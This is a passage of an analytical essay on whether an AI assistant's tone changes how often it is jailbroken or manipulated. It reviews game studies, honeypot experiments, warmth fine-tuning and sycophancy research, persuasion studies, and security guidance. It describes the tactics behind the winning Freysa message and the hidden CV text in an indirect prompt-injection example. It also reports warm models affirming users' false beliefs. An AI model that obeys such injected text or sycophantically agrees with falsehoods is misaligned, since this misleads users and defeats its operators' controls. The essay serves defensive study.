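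Players sent about 2.5 messages each, compared with 33 to 52 attempts per task in OpenAI's exercise. The tasks were very different, but the charge for each message is an obvious reason for the gap. By the end, a message was worth buying only if the player thought it had at least a 1% chance of winning. Charging for attempts, or limiting them, may therefore reduce n far more than any change of tone could.

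The winning message imitated new instructions from the game's operators, redefined the tool for paying money out as one for taking money in, and then offered a $100 donation. It also told the model to leave out apologies and explanations. It did not try to charm Freysa or show it pity. Freysa's instructions and source code were public, so players could study how it worked instead of responding to its personality. A different personality might have attracted other players or led them to try other things first, but there was no version of Freysa with a different personality to compare.

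Aegis, the character in a research game about privacy, was much colder. In *Cracking Aegis*, Fu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and instructed it to be "proud, cold, arrogant, and condescending" but not rude. Twenty-two players pretended to be a missing scientist and tried to get passwords, locations and surveillance footage from Aegis. The 21 who completed the game averaged 34 rounds of dialogue.

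The researchers counted twelve tactics in the players' messages. The most common are shown below, along with some that appealed to emotion.

| Tactic | Players who used it | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing personal stories or memories | 19 | 77 |
| Giving direct orders | 20 | 70 |
| Making up false answers | 14 | 66 |
| Appealing to feelings or a shared past | 15 | not stated |
| Pretending to be ill, hurt or drunk | 10 | not stated |
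| Flattery | 6 | not stated |

Some players also threatened Aegis. One did so after emotional appeals had failed, saying she would cut off its power.

Most players tried an emotional appeal even though Aegis had a cold manner. But the game can't show whether they would have made more such appeals to a warm character, or threatened it less. The plot also encouraged emotional stories, since players were impersonating someone who had once worked closely with Aegis. And the designers had written Aegis to give in to clever persuasion, so persistence worked in a way that it shouldn't against a real safety rule.

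Early testers found Aegis too rude and too easy to persuade. The designers softened its tone and also made it less likely to reveal secrets, so comparing the versions wouldn't isolate the effect of tone either. Even after this change, Aegis called the player's question about the scientists' belongings "Pathetic" in a sample reply, which counts as contempt rather than coldness by the definitions used here.

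The players also had to send their messages to a researcher, who pasted them into the game during a video call. Someone alone with an assistant might swear at it more or try something more embarrassing.

### Real intruders and randomised messages

Criminologists have run the experiment that is missing for AI assistants, but on people who break into computers. They set up honeypots, computers that look real but exist to record intruders, and randomly varied the message that appeared after someone broke in. Nobody had recruited, paid or instructed the intruders.

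*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) describes two experiments, one with 86 computers and one with 502. Some of the computers displayed a long legal notice saying that access was prohibited, the owner was monitoring activity and intruders could face penalties. Intruders who saw the notice left sooner on average, but they were no more likely to leave immediately, and they broke in again just as often.

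Later tests were less encouraging. CrimeSolutions' *Program Profile*, a review from the US Justice Department, covers the first of those experiments and two later studies. In one, by Wilson and colleagues, intruders broke into 660 computers, about half of which displayed a short notice that all activity was under surveillance. The notice didn't reduce repeat visits or make intruders less likely to type commands on their first visit. In the other, by Testa and colleagues, a legal notice had no clear overall effect on whether intruders explored the computer or changed who could access its files. The review rates warning banners "Ineffective".

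Testa's study and Maimon's second experiment both used 502 computers, so they may cover the same machines and be less independent than they seem. Still, these results give little reason to expect a stern, official tone to deter attackers.

### A friendly message, a legal notice and a threat

Another experiment compared three tones on 295 honeypots at a Chinese university. The first message, signed "Over-worked admin", began "Greetings friend", congratulated the intruder on getting in and asked them not to harm the system. The second was the legal notice. The third said the owner had the intruder's internet address and that there would be no consequences if they logged out at once. A fourth group saw no message.

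Jones (2014), in *The Restrictive Deterrent Effect of Warning Messages*, found that intruders who saw the friendly message were generally less likely to type commands and typed fewer of them. The legal notice and the threat made no significant difference. Howell, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages*, used the same data to study whether intruders checked for danger before doing anything else. (They describe Jones as finding that the legal notice and the threat increased the use of commands, which her own abstract contradicts.)

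| Message | Break-ins with at least one command | First command gathered information about the computer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 132 | 61% |
| Friendly | 81 | 56% |
| Legal notice | 135 | 62% |
| Threat | 130 | 62% |

The first column fits Jones's finding. If random assignment divided the 1,548 break-ins equally, about 21% of intruders who saw the friendly message typed anything, compared with about 34% in the other groups. These percentages are estimates because Howell and colleagues don't give the number assigned to each group. The gap is also less certain because the same intruder may have broken into several computers.

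The second column shows no reliable effect. Only one of the 36 comparisons in the main statistical analysis was significant, and it concerned a command that intruders had used just 17 times. Chance alone would produce about two significant results. The comparison leaves out everyone who typed nothing. If the friendly message put off some intruders, those who remained may have been more determined than the active intruders in the other groups, which could hide an effect.

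Howell and colleagues expected the friendly message to suggest that nobody capable was guarding the system. This resembles the worry that a warm assistant seems like an easy target. If the message did give intruders that impression, they evidently didn't take much advantage of it. This is the most encouraging behavioural evidence for warmth from people already attacking a system, but it comes from one dataset and one unusual message.

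Conversational messages had less promising results in *Who Are You?* (Smith, 2017), which used about 250 honeypots in Israel that recorded more than 60,000 break-ins during 2015. Half of the intruders saw messages that began with "who are you?" and "Why are you here?", then told them that the owner was tracking them and asked them to disconnect. The messages did not significantly change how often intruders downloaded, deleted or shut down anything.

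Smith reports that intruders checked the computer's command history in 8.3% of sessions with the messages, compared with 0.3% of sessions without them. But 8.3% of the 30,407 sessions with messages would be about 2,500, and Smith also reports that no command appeared more than 200 times. One of these figures must be wrong, so it isn't clear how curious the messages made people.

### How far intruders resemble jailbreakers

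The honeypot experiments randomised the wording of a message and recorded what unrecruited attackers did next, as a good test of an assistant's tone would. They are most relevant to what an assistant should say after it detects an attack. They don't show whether tone makes anyone start attacking, because intruders saw the message only after breaking in.

Intruders could also ignore the message and carry on using the computer, whereas a jailbreaker who receives a refusal has to find another way to get the answer. A legal notice might still discourage someone from spending another hour trying to get past a block, even if it doesn't make them leave a system they can already use.

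Many intruders may never have read the messages. Howell and colleagues suggest that some couldn't understand them. Others were probably automated programs, which would help explain why more than two-thirds of the break-ins in their data involved no commands. Jailbreakers usually have to read the assistant's reply to know whether an attack worked, so tone has more chance to affect them.

The friendly message may also have worked because it came from someone who claimed to be overworked and would have to repair any damage, so harming the system meant harming a person. An assistant can't easily make the same appeal. If it pleaded for itself, it might get much less sympathy, because many people feel little guilt about exploiting machines. It could instead mention the people a harmful answer might hurt, but nobody has tested whether that would make attackers stop.

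## Whether a persona makes the model itself easier to sway

A tone that discourages some attackers could still lead to more breaches if it makes each remaining attack more likely to work. In the breach formula, this would raise s, the success rate per attempt. Researchers can study s without human attackers by giving a model different personas, sending each version the same messages and comparing the answers.

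Users can sway a model into agreeing with something false or doing something its rules forbid. Most research on warmth is about false agreement, while a developer worried about jailbreaks cares mainly about rule-breaking.

### Warmth training and false beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues retrained five models from 2024: two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in them to sound warmer without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with the original.

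| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate after warm training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical questions | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 points |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the test. Training them to be warmer raised those rates by 7.4 percentage points on average. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which must describe particular models or conditions, since the average rise on every test was smaller.

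The researchers also added a wrong answer to each question, such as "I think the answer is London". Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's belief whether or not it is correct. Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm the false belief, and their error rate was 11 points higher. The gap was 6.8 points when the question included no stated belief or emotional remark. So only about four of the 11 points come from warm models being easier to sway, and the rest from their being wrong more often anyway.

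The gap also depended on the emotion the user expressed. It grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, even when the user stated no false belief. Anger made no reliable difference, and admiration or deference towards the model narrowed the gap to 5.2 points. Expressing sadness might therefore help a user mislead a warm model, but this experiment gives no evidence that anger or flattery would be especially effective.

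Warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. A more important check was to retrain three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Cold models made fewer errors than warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. This suggests the warm style caused the extra errors, though the two styles may have differed in more than warmth.

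### Whether warm models still refuse

Ibrahim and colleagues tested refusals with AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Warm and original models refused at similar rates. This result, the paper's most relevant to jailbreaking, suggests that a model can become more agreeable about facts without becoming more likely to break its rules.

The researchers kept refusals in the training conversations to avoid teaching the models to stop refusing. A developer who trains a companion app only on affectionate chat might get a worse result. AdvBench consists of plain requests, and a model that refuses those may still give in to a disguised request or to someone who keeps arguing.

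Agreeing with false claims can be a security problem when a rule depends on facts the user supplies, as a refund bot's rules do. None of these experiments tested such a case, but it is where developers should worry most about the sycophancy results.

In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) set out to show that warmth training does weaken resistance to jailbreaks. They used a similar warm rewriting method on four small models, once with general conversations and once with mental health conversations. The figures below are calculated from their published rates.

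| Model | Change in jailbreak success, general conversations | Change, mental health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9 points | +23 points |
| SmolLM3-3B | +14 points | −14 points |
| Mistral-7B | −25 points | +2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −39 points | −35 points |

Jailbreak success rose in four of the eight cases and fell in the other four. For two models, it rose or fell depending on which conversations the researchers trained them on. This suggests that warmth doesn't always weaken a model's rules, and that the choice of training data probably matters at least as much as warmth.

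The measurements are also rough. Attacks on the unmodified Qwen model succeeded 40% of the time in one experiment and 51% in the other, on what appears to be the same test. A program counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of about 30 refusal phrases, which can badly overstate success. This method is particularly unsuitable for comparing tones because a warm refusal may use different words from a standard one.

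Cheung and Yang also set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, at 20 times the rate Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models. Heavy retraining can disrupt a model's refusals even when the new material is harmless. The two studies' results may therefore differ because of how much the researchers changed the models, as well as how they scored the replies.

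### Warmth or retraining

The main challenge to the findings on accuracy is also that retraining itself may do the damage. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations. One version of each model learned from the original replies and another from warm rewrites. These are averages of the published scores for the three models.

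| Test | Before training | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests (BeaverTails) | 88% | 87% | 85% |

Accuracy fell by about the same amount whether the models were trained on warm or neutral replies, so the warm tone can't explain most of the loss in these models. Safe responses became slightly rarer after warm training, but the two-point difference from neutral training may be due to chance.

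This doesn't overturn the earlier study, which used cold training as a control, with larger models and about a tenth as many conversations. Both results could be correct if heavy training damages small models whatever the tone, while lighter training of larger models leaves the effect of tone visible. An experiment with original, warm and cold replies on the same large models would test this explanation.

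The challenge is weakest on sycophancy. Before any retraining, the three models already sided with the user on more than 93% of Shi and colleagues' sycophancy questions. Warmth could hardly have raised that rate, so the test couldn't have detected the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

A second experiment gives some reason to still suspect that warmth makes models easier to sway. The researchers trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. Average accuracy on the three factual tests and the average rate of safe responses then stayed within about one point of the original, even with warm replies. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, honesty fell from 50% to 27% in Llama, from 31% to 22% in Qwen and from 68% to 55% in DeepSeek.

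Models trained to vary their tone by subject did better on this test than the uniformly warm ones in all three cases. But the test had only 125 questions, and only the Llama difference is far larger than chance would produce. And in the first experiment, the warm models were more honest under pressure than the neutral ones. The study is therefore good evidence that retraining causes much of the lost accuracy, but it doesn't rule out that warmth makes models easier to pressure.

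### Personas set by a prompt

Many developers set a persona with a system prompt, without retraining the model. Ibrahim and colleagues put the same warmth instructions in the system prompts of three of their models. Accuracy sometimes fell, by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama when users stated false beliefs, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning.

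Shi and colleagues also found that a prompt's effect depends on the model and the task, so a developer can't safely assume that a prompt that works well with one model will work well with another. A warm prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's score on general facts from 73% to 62%, while a prompt that asked for warmth only in response to emotional content avoided the loss. With the small Llama model, the warm prompt raised the maths score from 39% to 65% but halved the score for medical reasoning.

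Studies of how prompts affect refusals have tested personality traits instead of warmth. Agreeableness, which covers kindness, trust and cooperation, is the closest to warmth of the "Big Five" traits, a standard description of personality in psychology. In *Bullying the Machine*, Xu, Sanghi and Kankanhalli (2025) gave four open models prompts that raised or lowered one of these traits at a time. Another language model then put the models under psychological pressure for five rounds to try to get harmful answers.

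Models gave fewer unsafe replies with agreeable personas than with their default ones, and more with disagreeable personas. This is evidence against the idea that kindness makes a model easier to sway. Conscientious personas were also safer, but extroverted ones, which the prompts described as talkative and enthusiastic, were less safe. A "friendly" assistant might be both kind and enthusiastic, so these results don't predict whether making an assistant friendlier would make it more or less safe.

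The disagreeable personas are a poor stand-in for a cold assistant, because their prompts described a character who starts quarrels and is sometimes rude. An automatic filter marked a conversation as unsafe if any reply contained unsafe material, including hate speech, so a quarrelsome character could fail the test by being abusive without giving the attacker anything useful. The prompts also described the models as characters in a role-playing game, whereas a model with a developer's persona normally still presents itself as an assistant.

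Conscientiousness also mattered in Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*. They used system prompts to set personality traits in five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that low conscientiousness worsened scores for truthfulness, ethics and sycophancy. The sycophancy test measured how often a model changed its answer when the user disputed it. But the low-conscientiousness prompt described the model as "extremely irresponsible" and "extremely careless", and general knowledge scores also fell in some models. No developer would choose that persona for a helpline, so the result is more useful as a warning about attackers who can write their own system prompts.

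*The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests why a role-played character may be riskier than an assistant with a particular manner. It identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how close the model is to its default assistant persona. A jailbreak that assigned the model an unethical character moved it away from that persona, and it began to give harmful answers. Limiting how far the activity could move stopped the harmful answers in that example. Ordinary requests for explanations also brought the model back towards its default, and it then refused the next harmful question about half the time.

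A companion character with a name and a past may move the model further from its default than a warm assistant that still presents itself as an assistant. The experiment didn't compare the two, so a developer of companion characters would need to test this.

### Ordinary persuasion

Models with no special persona also respond to social pressure. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash in 126,000 conversations, each containing a request for help making a regulated substance. Half of the conversations used one of seven well-known principles of persuasion, and the other half used a similar message without the principle.

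The models complied with 35.3% of the ordinary messages and 51.3% of the persuasive ones. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. The 16-point difference is more useful than either rate, and it shows that an attacker can raise s without technical skill.

Praise and favours had the smallest effects of the seven, about seven points each, though one might expect them to work best if models responded to friendliness as people do. The models' reasoning sometimes included a remark that the user was flattering them. The researchers caution that the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the message.

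Newer models seem harder to persuade. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), a preliminary study by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, the same principles raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. Some of the difference may come from the requests, since that study also made a much milder one, asking the model to insult the user. Lennart Meincke told the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton, "I'd be surprised if the problem ever goes away completely."

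Meincke and colleagues suggest that models pick up these responses from human writing, and that training on human feedback strengthens them by rewarding polite, cooperative answers. If so, training a model to be friendlier might also make it easier to persuade. But their experiment didn't vary the models' personas. Repeating it with warm, formal and cold system prompts would show whether persuasion increases compliance more under one tone than another.

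### Personalities that users can choose

Some existing products would allow a better test. OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* describes settings such as Default, Friendly, Efficient and Cynical, which make ChatGPT answer the same question in noticeably different tones. OpenAI could run its standard jailbreak tests under each setting. As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published safety results broken down by personality.

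The closest published figures compare model versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than the company's earlier chat model. The new model resisted known jailbreaks better than its predecessor. On difficult conversations chosen to expose weaknesses, it did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant in every area. It did slightly worse than the October 2025 version in four areas, including sexual content and emotional reliance.

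So a company can release a more conversational model that is also harder to jailbreak. The comparison doesn't show how the conversational style affected jailbreak resistance, because OpenAI also changed other things between versions, including how the model follows instructions and when it reasons before answering.

### Whether developers can remove the trade-off

Ibrahim and colleagues think the tension between warmth and accuracy is real, since it appeared in five models and with both fine-tuning and prompts. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so a model trained on human conversation could learn that kindness and agreement go together. The researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warm would make it less accurate, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

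Current models respond well to a simpler remedy tested in *FIGS* (2026), a system prompt that asks for warmth in proportion to the situation but also tells the model to hold its position under pressure.

| Model | Sycophancy with the ordinary prompt | Sycophancy with the warm but firm prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
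| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

The models still acknowledged users' feelings appropriately in almost every sample. However, a third prompt with the same rules and a neutral tone reduced sycophancy by another 5 to 18 points. That difference is a better estimate of how much warmth increases sycophancy than the large improvement in the table, which comes mostly from the instructions to stay firm. But with the neutral prompt, the models failed to acknowledge users' feelings properly in 8% to 42% of samples.

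Cheung and Yang tried to separate warmth from compliance through training. They rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical and the assistant's replies to be warm and calm, so that a model would learn to stay kind without giving in. Jailbreaks succeeded less often than after ordinary warm training in all four models, with both sets of conversations.

With general conversations, only Llama's improvement was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. On a second test of harmful answers, Qwen did worse with the new method than with ordinary warm training. Part of the improvement may also come from less useful answers. In one of the paper's examples, the retrained model avoided a harmful answer by repeating much the same general introduction for five turns.

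Training a model directly to follow its rules has produced clearer results. OpenAI's hardened GPT-5-Mini was much harder for paid attackers to defeat, and its style became only slightly less likeable. The model was not deliberately made warm, but the result suggests that a developer can make a model follow its rules more reliably without losing much of its likeable style.

A warm model may be most vulnerable in long conversations, where an attacker can build up to a request gradually. Cheung and Yang ran a pilot of such attacks on two models, with 50 samples each. Three succeeded against the ordinary warm model and one against the model trained to stay calm with difficult users, a difference that could easily be chance.

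## Choosing a persona as a security decision

A warmer persona might lead fewer users to attack the assistant but make each attack more likely to succeed, which would move two terms of the breach formula in opposite directions. Nobody has measured both changes on the same assistant, so the following example uses invented numbers to show how far the number of attacks would have to fall to offset a given rise in their success rate.

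### Fewer attackers against easier attacks

Suppose a neutral assistant has 1,000,000 users and 1% of them try to jailbreak or manipulate it. Each of these 10,000 attackers makes five attempts, each with a 1% chance of working. An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%, so about 490 attackers succeed.

Now suppose that a warm persona cuts the number of attackers by 20% but raises the success rate per try to 1.5%. There are 8,000 attackers left, each with a 7.3% chance of success, so about 582 succeed, almost a fifth more than before. A developer who saw 2,000 fewer attackers might think the persona had improved security.

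| Invented case | Attackers | Tries each | Success per try | Attackers who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral persona | 10,000 | 5 | 1% | 490 |
| Warm persona, rules just as strong | 8,000 | 5 | 1% | 392 |
| Warm persona, attackers try once more | 8,000 | 6 | 1% | 468 |
| Warm persona, rules weaker | 8,000 | 5 | 1.5% | 582 |
| Break-even with weaker rules | 6,730 | 5 | 1.5% | 490 |

With the weaker rules, the number of attackers would have to fall by about 33% to offset the higher success rate per try. A 20% fall would offset a rise in that rate from 1% to about 1.26% at most. A test with 300 jailbreak prompts would have almost no chance of detecting a rise that small, since it amounts to about one extra success.

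A cold persona could have the opposite trade-off. If it provoked 20% more people to attack but cut the success rate per try to 0.7%, about 414 people would succeed, fewer than with the neutral persona.

### Attackers who keep trying

The example assumes that attackers give up after five tries. An attacker who makes 500 tries, each with a 1% chance of success, succeeds at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99^500, which is above 99%. If an off-putting tone made this attacker give up after 250 tries, the probability would still be 92%. To bring it down to about 5% for an attacker who makes all 500 tries, the developer would have to cut the chance of success per try from 1% to 0.01%.

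Many attackers of this kind use a program that sends a message, checks whether the reply contains the forbidden material and, if not, sends the next variation. The program doesn't feel guilty, frustrated or challenged, so none of the psychological reasons for expecting tone to matter apply to it. A person who has decided to spend a weekend on the problem reads the replies mostly to find out why the attempt failed.

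Even a few such attackers matter. If 100 of the 10,000 made 500 tries each, they would make up about 17% of the successful attackers, and a tone that deterred only casual attackers would not affect them.

Attackers may also be able to choose the tone. ChatGPT users can select a personality from a menu, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* describes a separate warmth setting with the options "more", "default" and "less". If one option is easier to jailbreak, an attacker who knows this will switch to it, so the relevant success rate is the one for the weakest option, even if it isn't the default.

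### Arguments for and against relying on tone

Every assistant has a tone, and a developer can change it in an afternoon by rewriting a few lines of the system prompt. But the same prompt can affect two models differently, so the developer has to repeat the jailbreak and accuracy tests after every change of persona or model, which may take far more work than the rewriting.

A considerate tone may also reduce frustration and casual abuse, but insults don't get anyone past the assistant's rules. A developer can adopt the tone for the sake of users and staff without counting it as a defence.

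The main argument against choosing a persona for security reasons is that no experiment has shown that tone changes how often people try to jailbreak an assistant. A developer could answer that the assistant's current tone is equally unproven, and that the way to find out is to run an experiment. That seems right to me, as long as nobody relaxes another safeguard because they expect the new persona to help.

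Making an assistant warmer may also make it less accurate, and the extra mistakes could provoke more abuse than the warmth prevents. But the loss of accuracy varies between models, and a developer can check for it before release.

Finally, some attackers never see the assistant's replies, so its tone can't encourage or discourage them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. The candidate has used hidden text in the CV to tell the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, an attack placed in material the assistant reads for a user. The same trick can work in an email, a web page or a comment in a computer program.

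This objection limits where tone could help, but tone could still affect people who talk to the assistant, such as a customer who argues with a refund bot and reads every reply. For a coding agent that mostly reads other people's files, attacks through those files may be the bigger danger, and the agent's tone towards the programmer doesn't affect them.

### What developers and security bodies advise

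OpenAI treats personality as a matter of style and tells ChatGPT users that changing it does not change the safety rules the model follows. This guidance describes how the product is meant to work and doesn't measure how reliably the model follows those rules under each personality. That reliability could differ even if the rules are identical.

OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* advises companies building their own assistants to start with a minimal personality, test it, and limit it to how the agent responds, not what the agent must do. It suggests a formal persona for legal and financial work because formality encourages precision and a businesslike tone, but it does not suggest that formality deters attackers.

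*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, similarly lets a company give Claude another name and personality but does not let it instruct Claude to abandon its principles while playing the part. A company can ask for a cheerful "Aria", but the persona is not supposed to make Claude accept requests it would otherwise refuse.

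The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes a list of the main security risks in applications built on language models, goes further and warns against relying on written instructions for security. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Even an attacker who never sees the exact wording can work out many of the restrictions by sending messages and watching the results. For example, someone who learns that a refund bot approves more requests when they include a sad story can exploit that without reading its prompt.

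OWASP wants software outside the model to enforce critical controls predictably and in a way that people can audit. One of its examples is a banking chatbot whose system prompt mentions a $5,000 daily transaction limit. A persuasive customer might get the chatbot to ignore the limit if it exists only in the prompt, but if the payment system enforces it, a $6,000 transfer fails however friendly or easily manipulated the chatbot is.

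OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list in August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP now advises that hidden instructions should not be the "sole" control for authorisation or for enforcing policy. This is compatible with using a persona prompt as one layer among several, which the 2025 wording seemed to exclude, but it does not support using one as the only layer.

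David C explains that instructions are unreliable because a language model processes its developer's instructions and an attacker's text in the same way, as a sequence from which it predicts the next piece of text. A conventional database, by contrast, can keep commands separate from the data it stores. Training can teach a model to give some instructions priority, but that doesn't create a firm boundary. He therefore expects some risk to remain and advises developers to limit what the system can do. For example, he recommends giving a model that reads a stranger's message only the privileges the developer would give the stranger.

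The reasoning from OWASP and David C applies to any persona that a developer sets with a prompt, because "be firm with suspicious users" is an instruction like any other. Neither source discusses warmth or coldness.

Microsoft and Anthropic do recommend some protective wording. Microsoft's *Safety system message templates* advises developers to tell the model what to do when it can't comply, since a clear refusal and a fallback help reduce unsafe answers. Microsoft also advises combining such messages with content filters and other measures. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* suggests system prompts that stress legal and ethical limits and specify how to refuse. It lists these prompts alongside separate screening models, monitoring and access restrictions.

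Anthropic's advice on wording isn't entirely consistent. Its sample refusal for a fictional company, "I cannot perform that action as it goes against AcmeCorp's values," gives a moral reason and offers no alternative. Yet Askell and colleagues criticise lecturing, needlessly assuming bad intent, and refusing without considering alternatives. The experiments on refusals support Askell and colleagues' approach on satisfaction. A company copying the sample could easily add an offer to help with something it does allow.

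### Tone compared with other defences

Fixing errors is probably the best way to reduce insults. Zeng and colleagues recommend treating an apology given instead of an answer as a sign that the answer needs improving, not as a reason to apologise again. Mistaken refusals are among the errors worth fixing, because they could push ordinary users to try a jailbreak.

Offering a next step after a refusal has better evidence than any change of tone, since changing the subject roughly halved repeat offences among Alexa users. Each next step must be safe by itself, though, or a patient attacker will collect them.

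Rate limits restrict the number of tries, n. Anthropic advises developers to tell users who repeatedly trigger the same refusal that they are breaking the rules, and to consider slowing them down or banning them. But people can open new accounts, and a strict limit will also affect users whose legitimate work keeps triggering refusals.

Checks outside the model reduce successful jailbreaks. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are separate models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. MediaPost reports that jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against an unprotected October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers running. Such checks take extra computing power and sometimes block harmless requests.

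The table below uses the invented example to give a rough sense of scale. The "casual" attackers are the 10,000 who make five tries each, with a 1% chance of success per try, and the determined attacker makes 500 tries. The effects of tone, the next step and the limit are guesses. The effect of outside checks is based on the roughly twentyfold reduction in Anthropic's test, which a different product might not achieve.

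| Defence | Casual attackers who succeed | Determined attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 490 | 99% |
| Tone deters a fifth of casual attackers | 392 | 99% |
| A next step makes half of casual attackers stop after one try | 295 | 99% |
| Three tries per account; the determined attacker has ten accounts | 297 | 26% |
| Outside checks | 26 | 23% |
| Outside checks and the limit of three tries | 15 | 1.5% |

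Only the limit and the checks make much difference to the determined attacker, and they work far better together. Even a tone that deterred half of all casual attackers would leave 245 successes, more than nine times as many as the checks alone would leave.

Better training can also make written instructions more dependable. In the OpenAI study that hardened GPT-5-Mini, Guo and colleagues found that, with a safety policy in the system prompt, the model behaved unsafely 6.6% of the time before the extra training and 0.7% after it. Its scores on science and mathematics tests barely changed. To keep an assistant firm, a developer would probably gain more by choosing a model with this kind of training than by making the persona sterner.

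### An experiment a developer could run

A developer with enough users could measure the effect of tone directly with an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product. The test should assign each account to a warm or a neutral persona and keep it there for several weeks. If it assigned each conversation separately, a user frustrated by a refusal from the neutral persona could retaliate against the warm one in a later conversation.

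The two versions should differ only in tone, as in the test of refusals suggested earlier, and users in the test shouldn't be able to change that tone. The outside checks should stay on for everyone, and the system should record what they block, because blocked jailbreaks also count as attempts.

Each behaviour needs its own count:

- the share of users who insult the assistant;
- the share who make at least one jailbreak attempt;
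- the share who make a false claim to win a concession, which a shop could check against its delivery records;
- the number of further tries after a refusal, including tries in later conversations;
- the number of breaches, and how much harm each could do;
- wrong answers and mistaken refusals.

Classifiers that run after the conversation can help count attempts to break or manipulate the assistant. Anthropic already uses offline classifiers, more powerful than its real-time ones, to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. People who don't know which persona each user had should check a sample of the results, with remarks that reveal the persona, such as thanks for a kind reply, removed beforehand.

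Breaches need to be weighted because they differ so much in harm. Suppose the developer gives a rude joke 1 point and working instructions for fraud 1,000 points. The neutral persona produces 400 rude jokes and two sets of fraud instructions, for 2,400 points. The warm one produces 300 jokes and four sets of instructions, for 4,300. The warm persona has about a quarter fewer breaches but nearly twice the weighted harm. However, the difference between two and four serious breaches could easily be chance.

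The number of users required depends mainly on how rare attempts are. To detect a fall in the attempt rate from 1.0% to 0.8%, with an 80% chance of detecting it if it is real and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't, the usual formula for the number of users per version is:

**N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ is 0.010 and p₂ is 0.008. The first term is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.0178 and the squared difference is 0.000004, so N is about 35,000 users per version, or 70,000 in total. That is about seven times the size of the experiment on Agnes AI, but a large company could easily run a test that big.

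An imperfect detector increases the number of users the test needs. Suppose it catches 80% of attackers but wrongly flags 1% of innocent users. Because innocent users far outnumber attackers, more than half of the flagged users would be innocent. The test would then need about 106,000 users per version.

Breaches are even rarer, so a developer would need almost a million users in each group to detect the difference between the 490 successes per million users in the worked example and the 582 under the warm persona. It would be more practical to measure the attempt rate and the number of tries on real users, and success per try separately by sending both versions the same attacks. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 7,700 independent attacks per version, which a program can send in a day. The formula can then combine the results. The attacks should resemble the ones real users make,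 since a persona might hold up well against prompts copied from a forum but poorly against a sad story.

Before testing a persona, the developer should decide what result would change its choice. A developer that wants a warm persona for security needs evidence that harm-weighted breaches fall. One that wants it because customers prefer it can set the largest increase in breaches it would accept, then test whether the true increase is likely to be smaller. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough if the test has too few users to rule out a serious increase.
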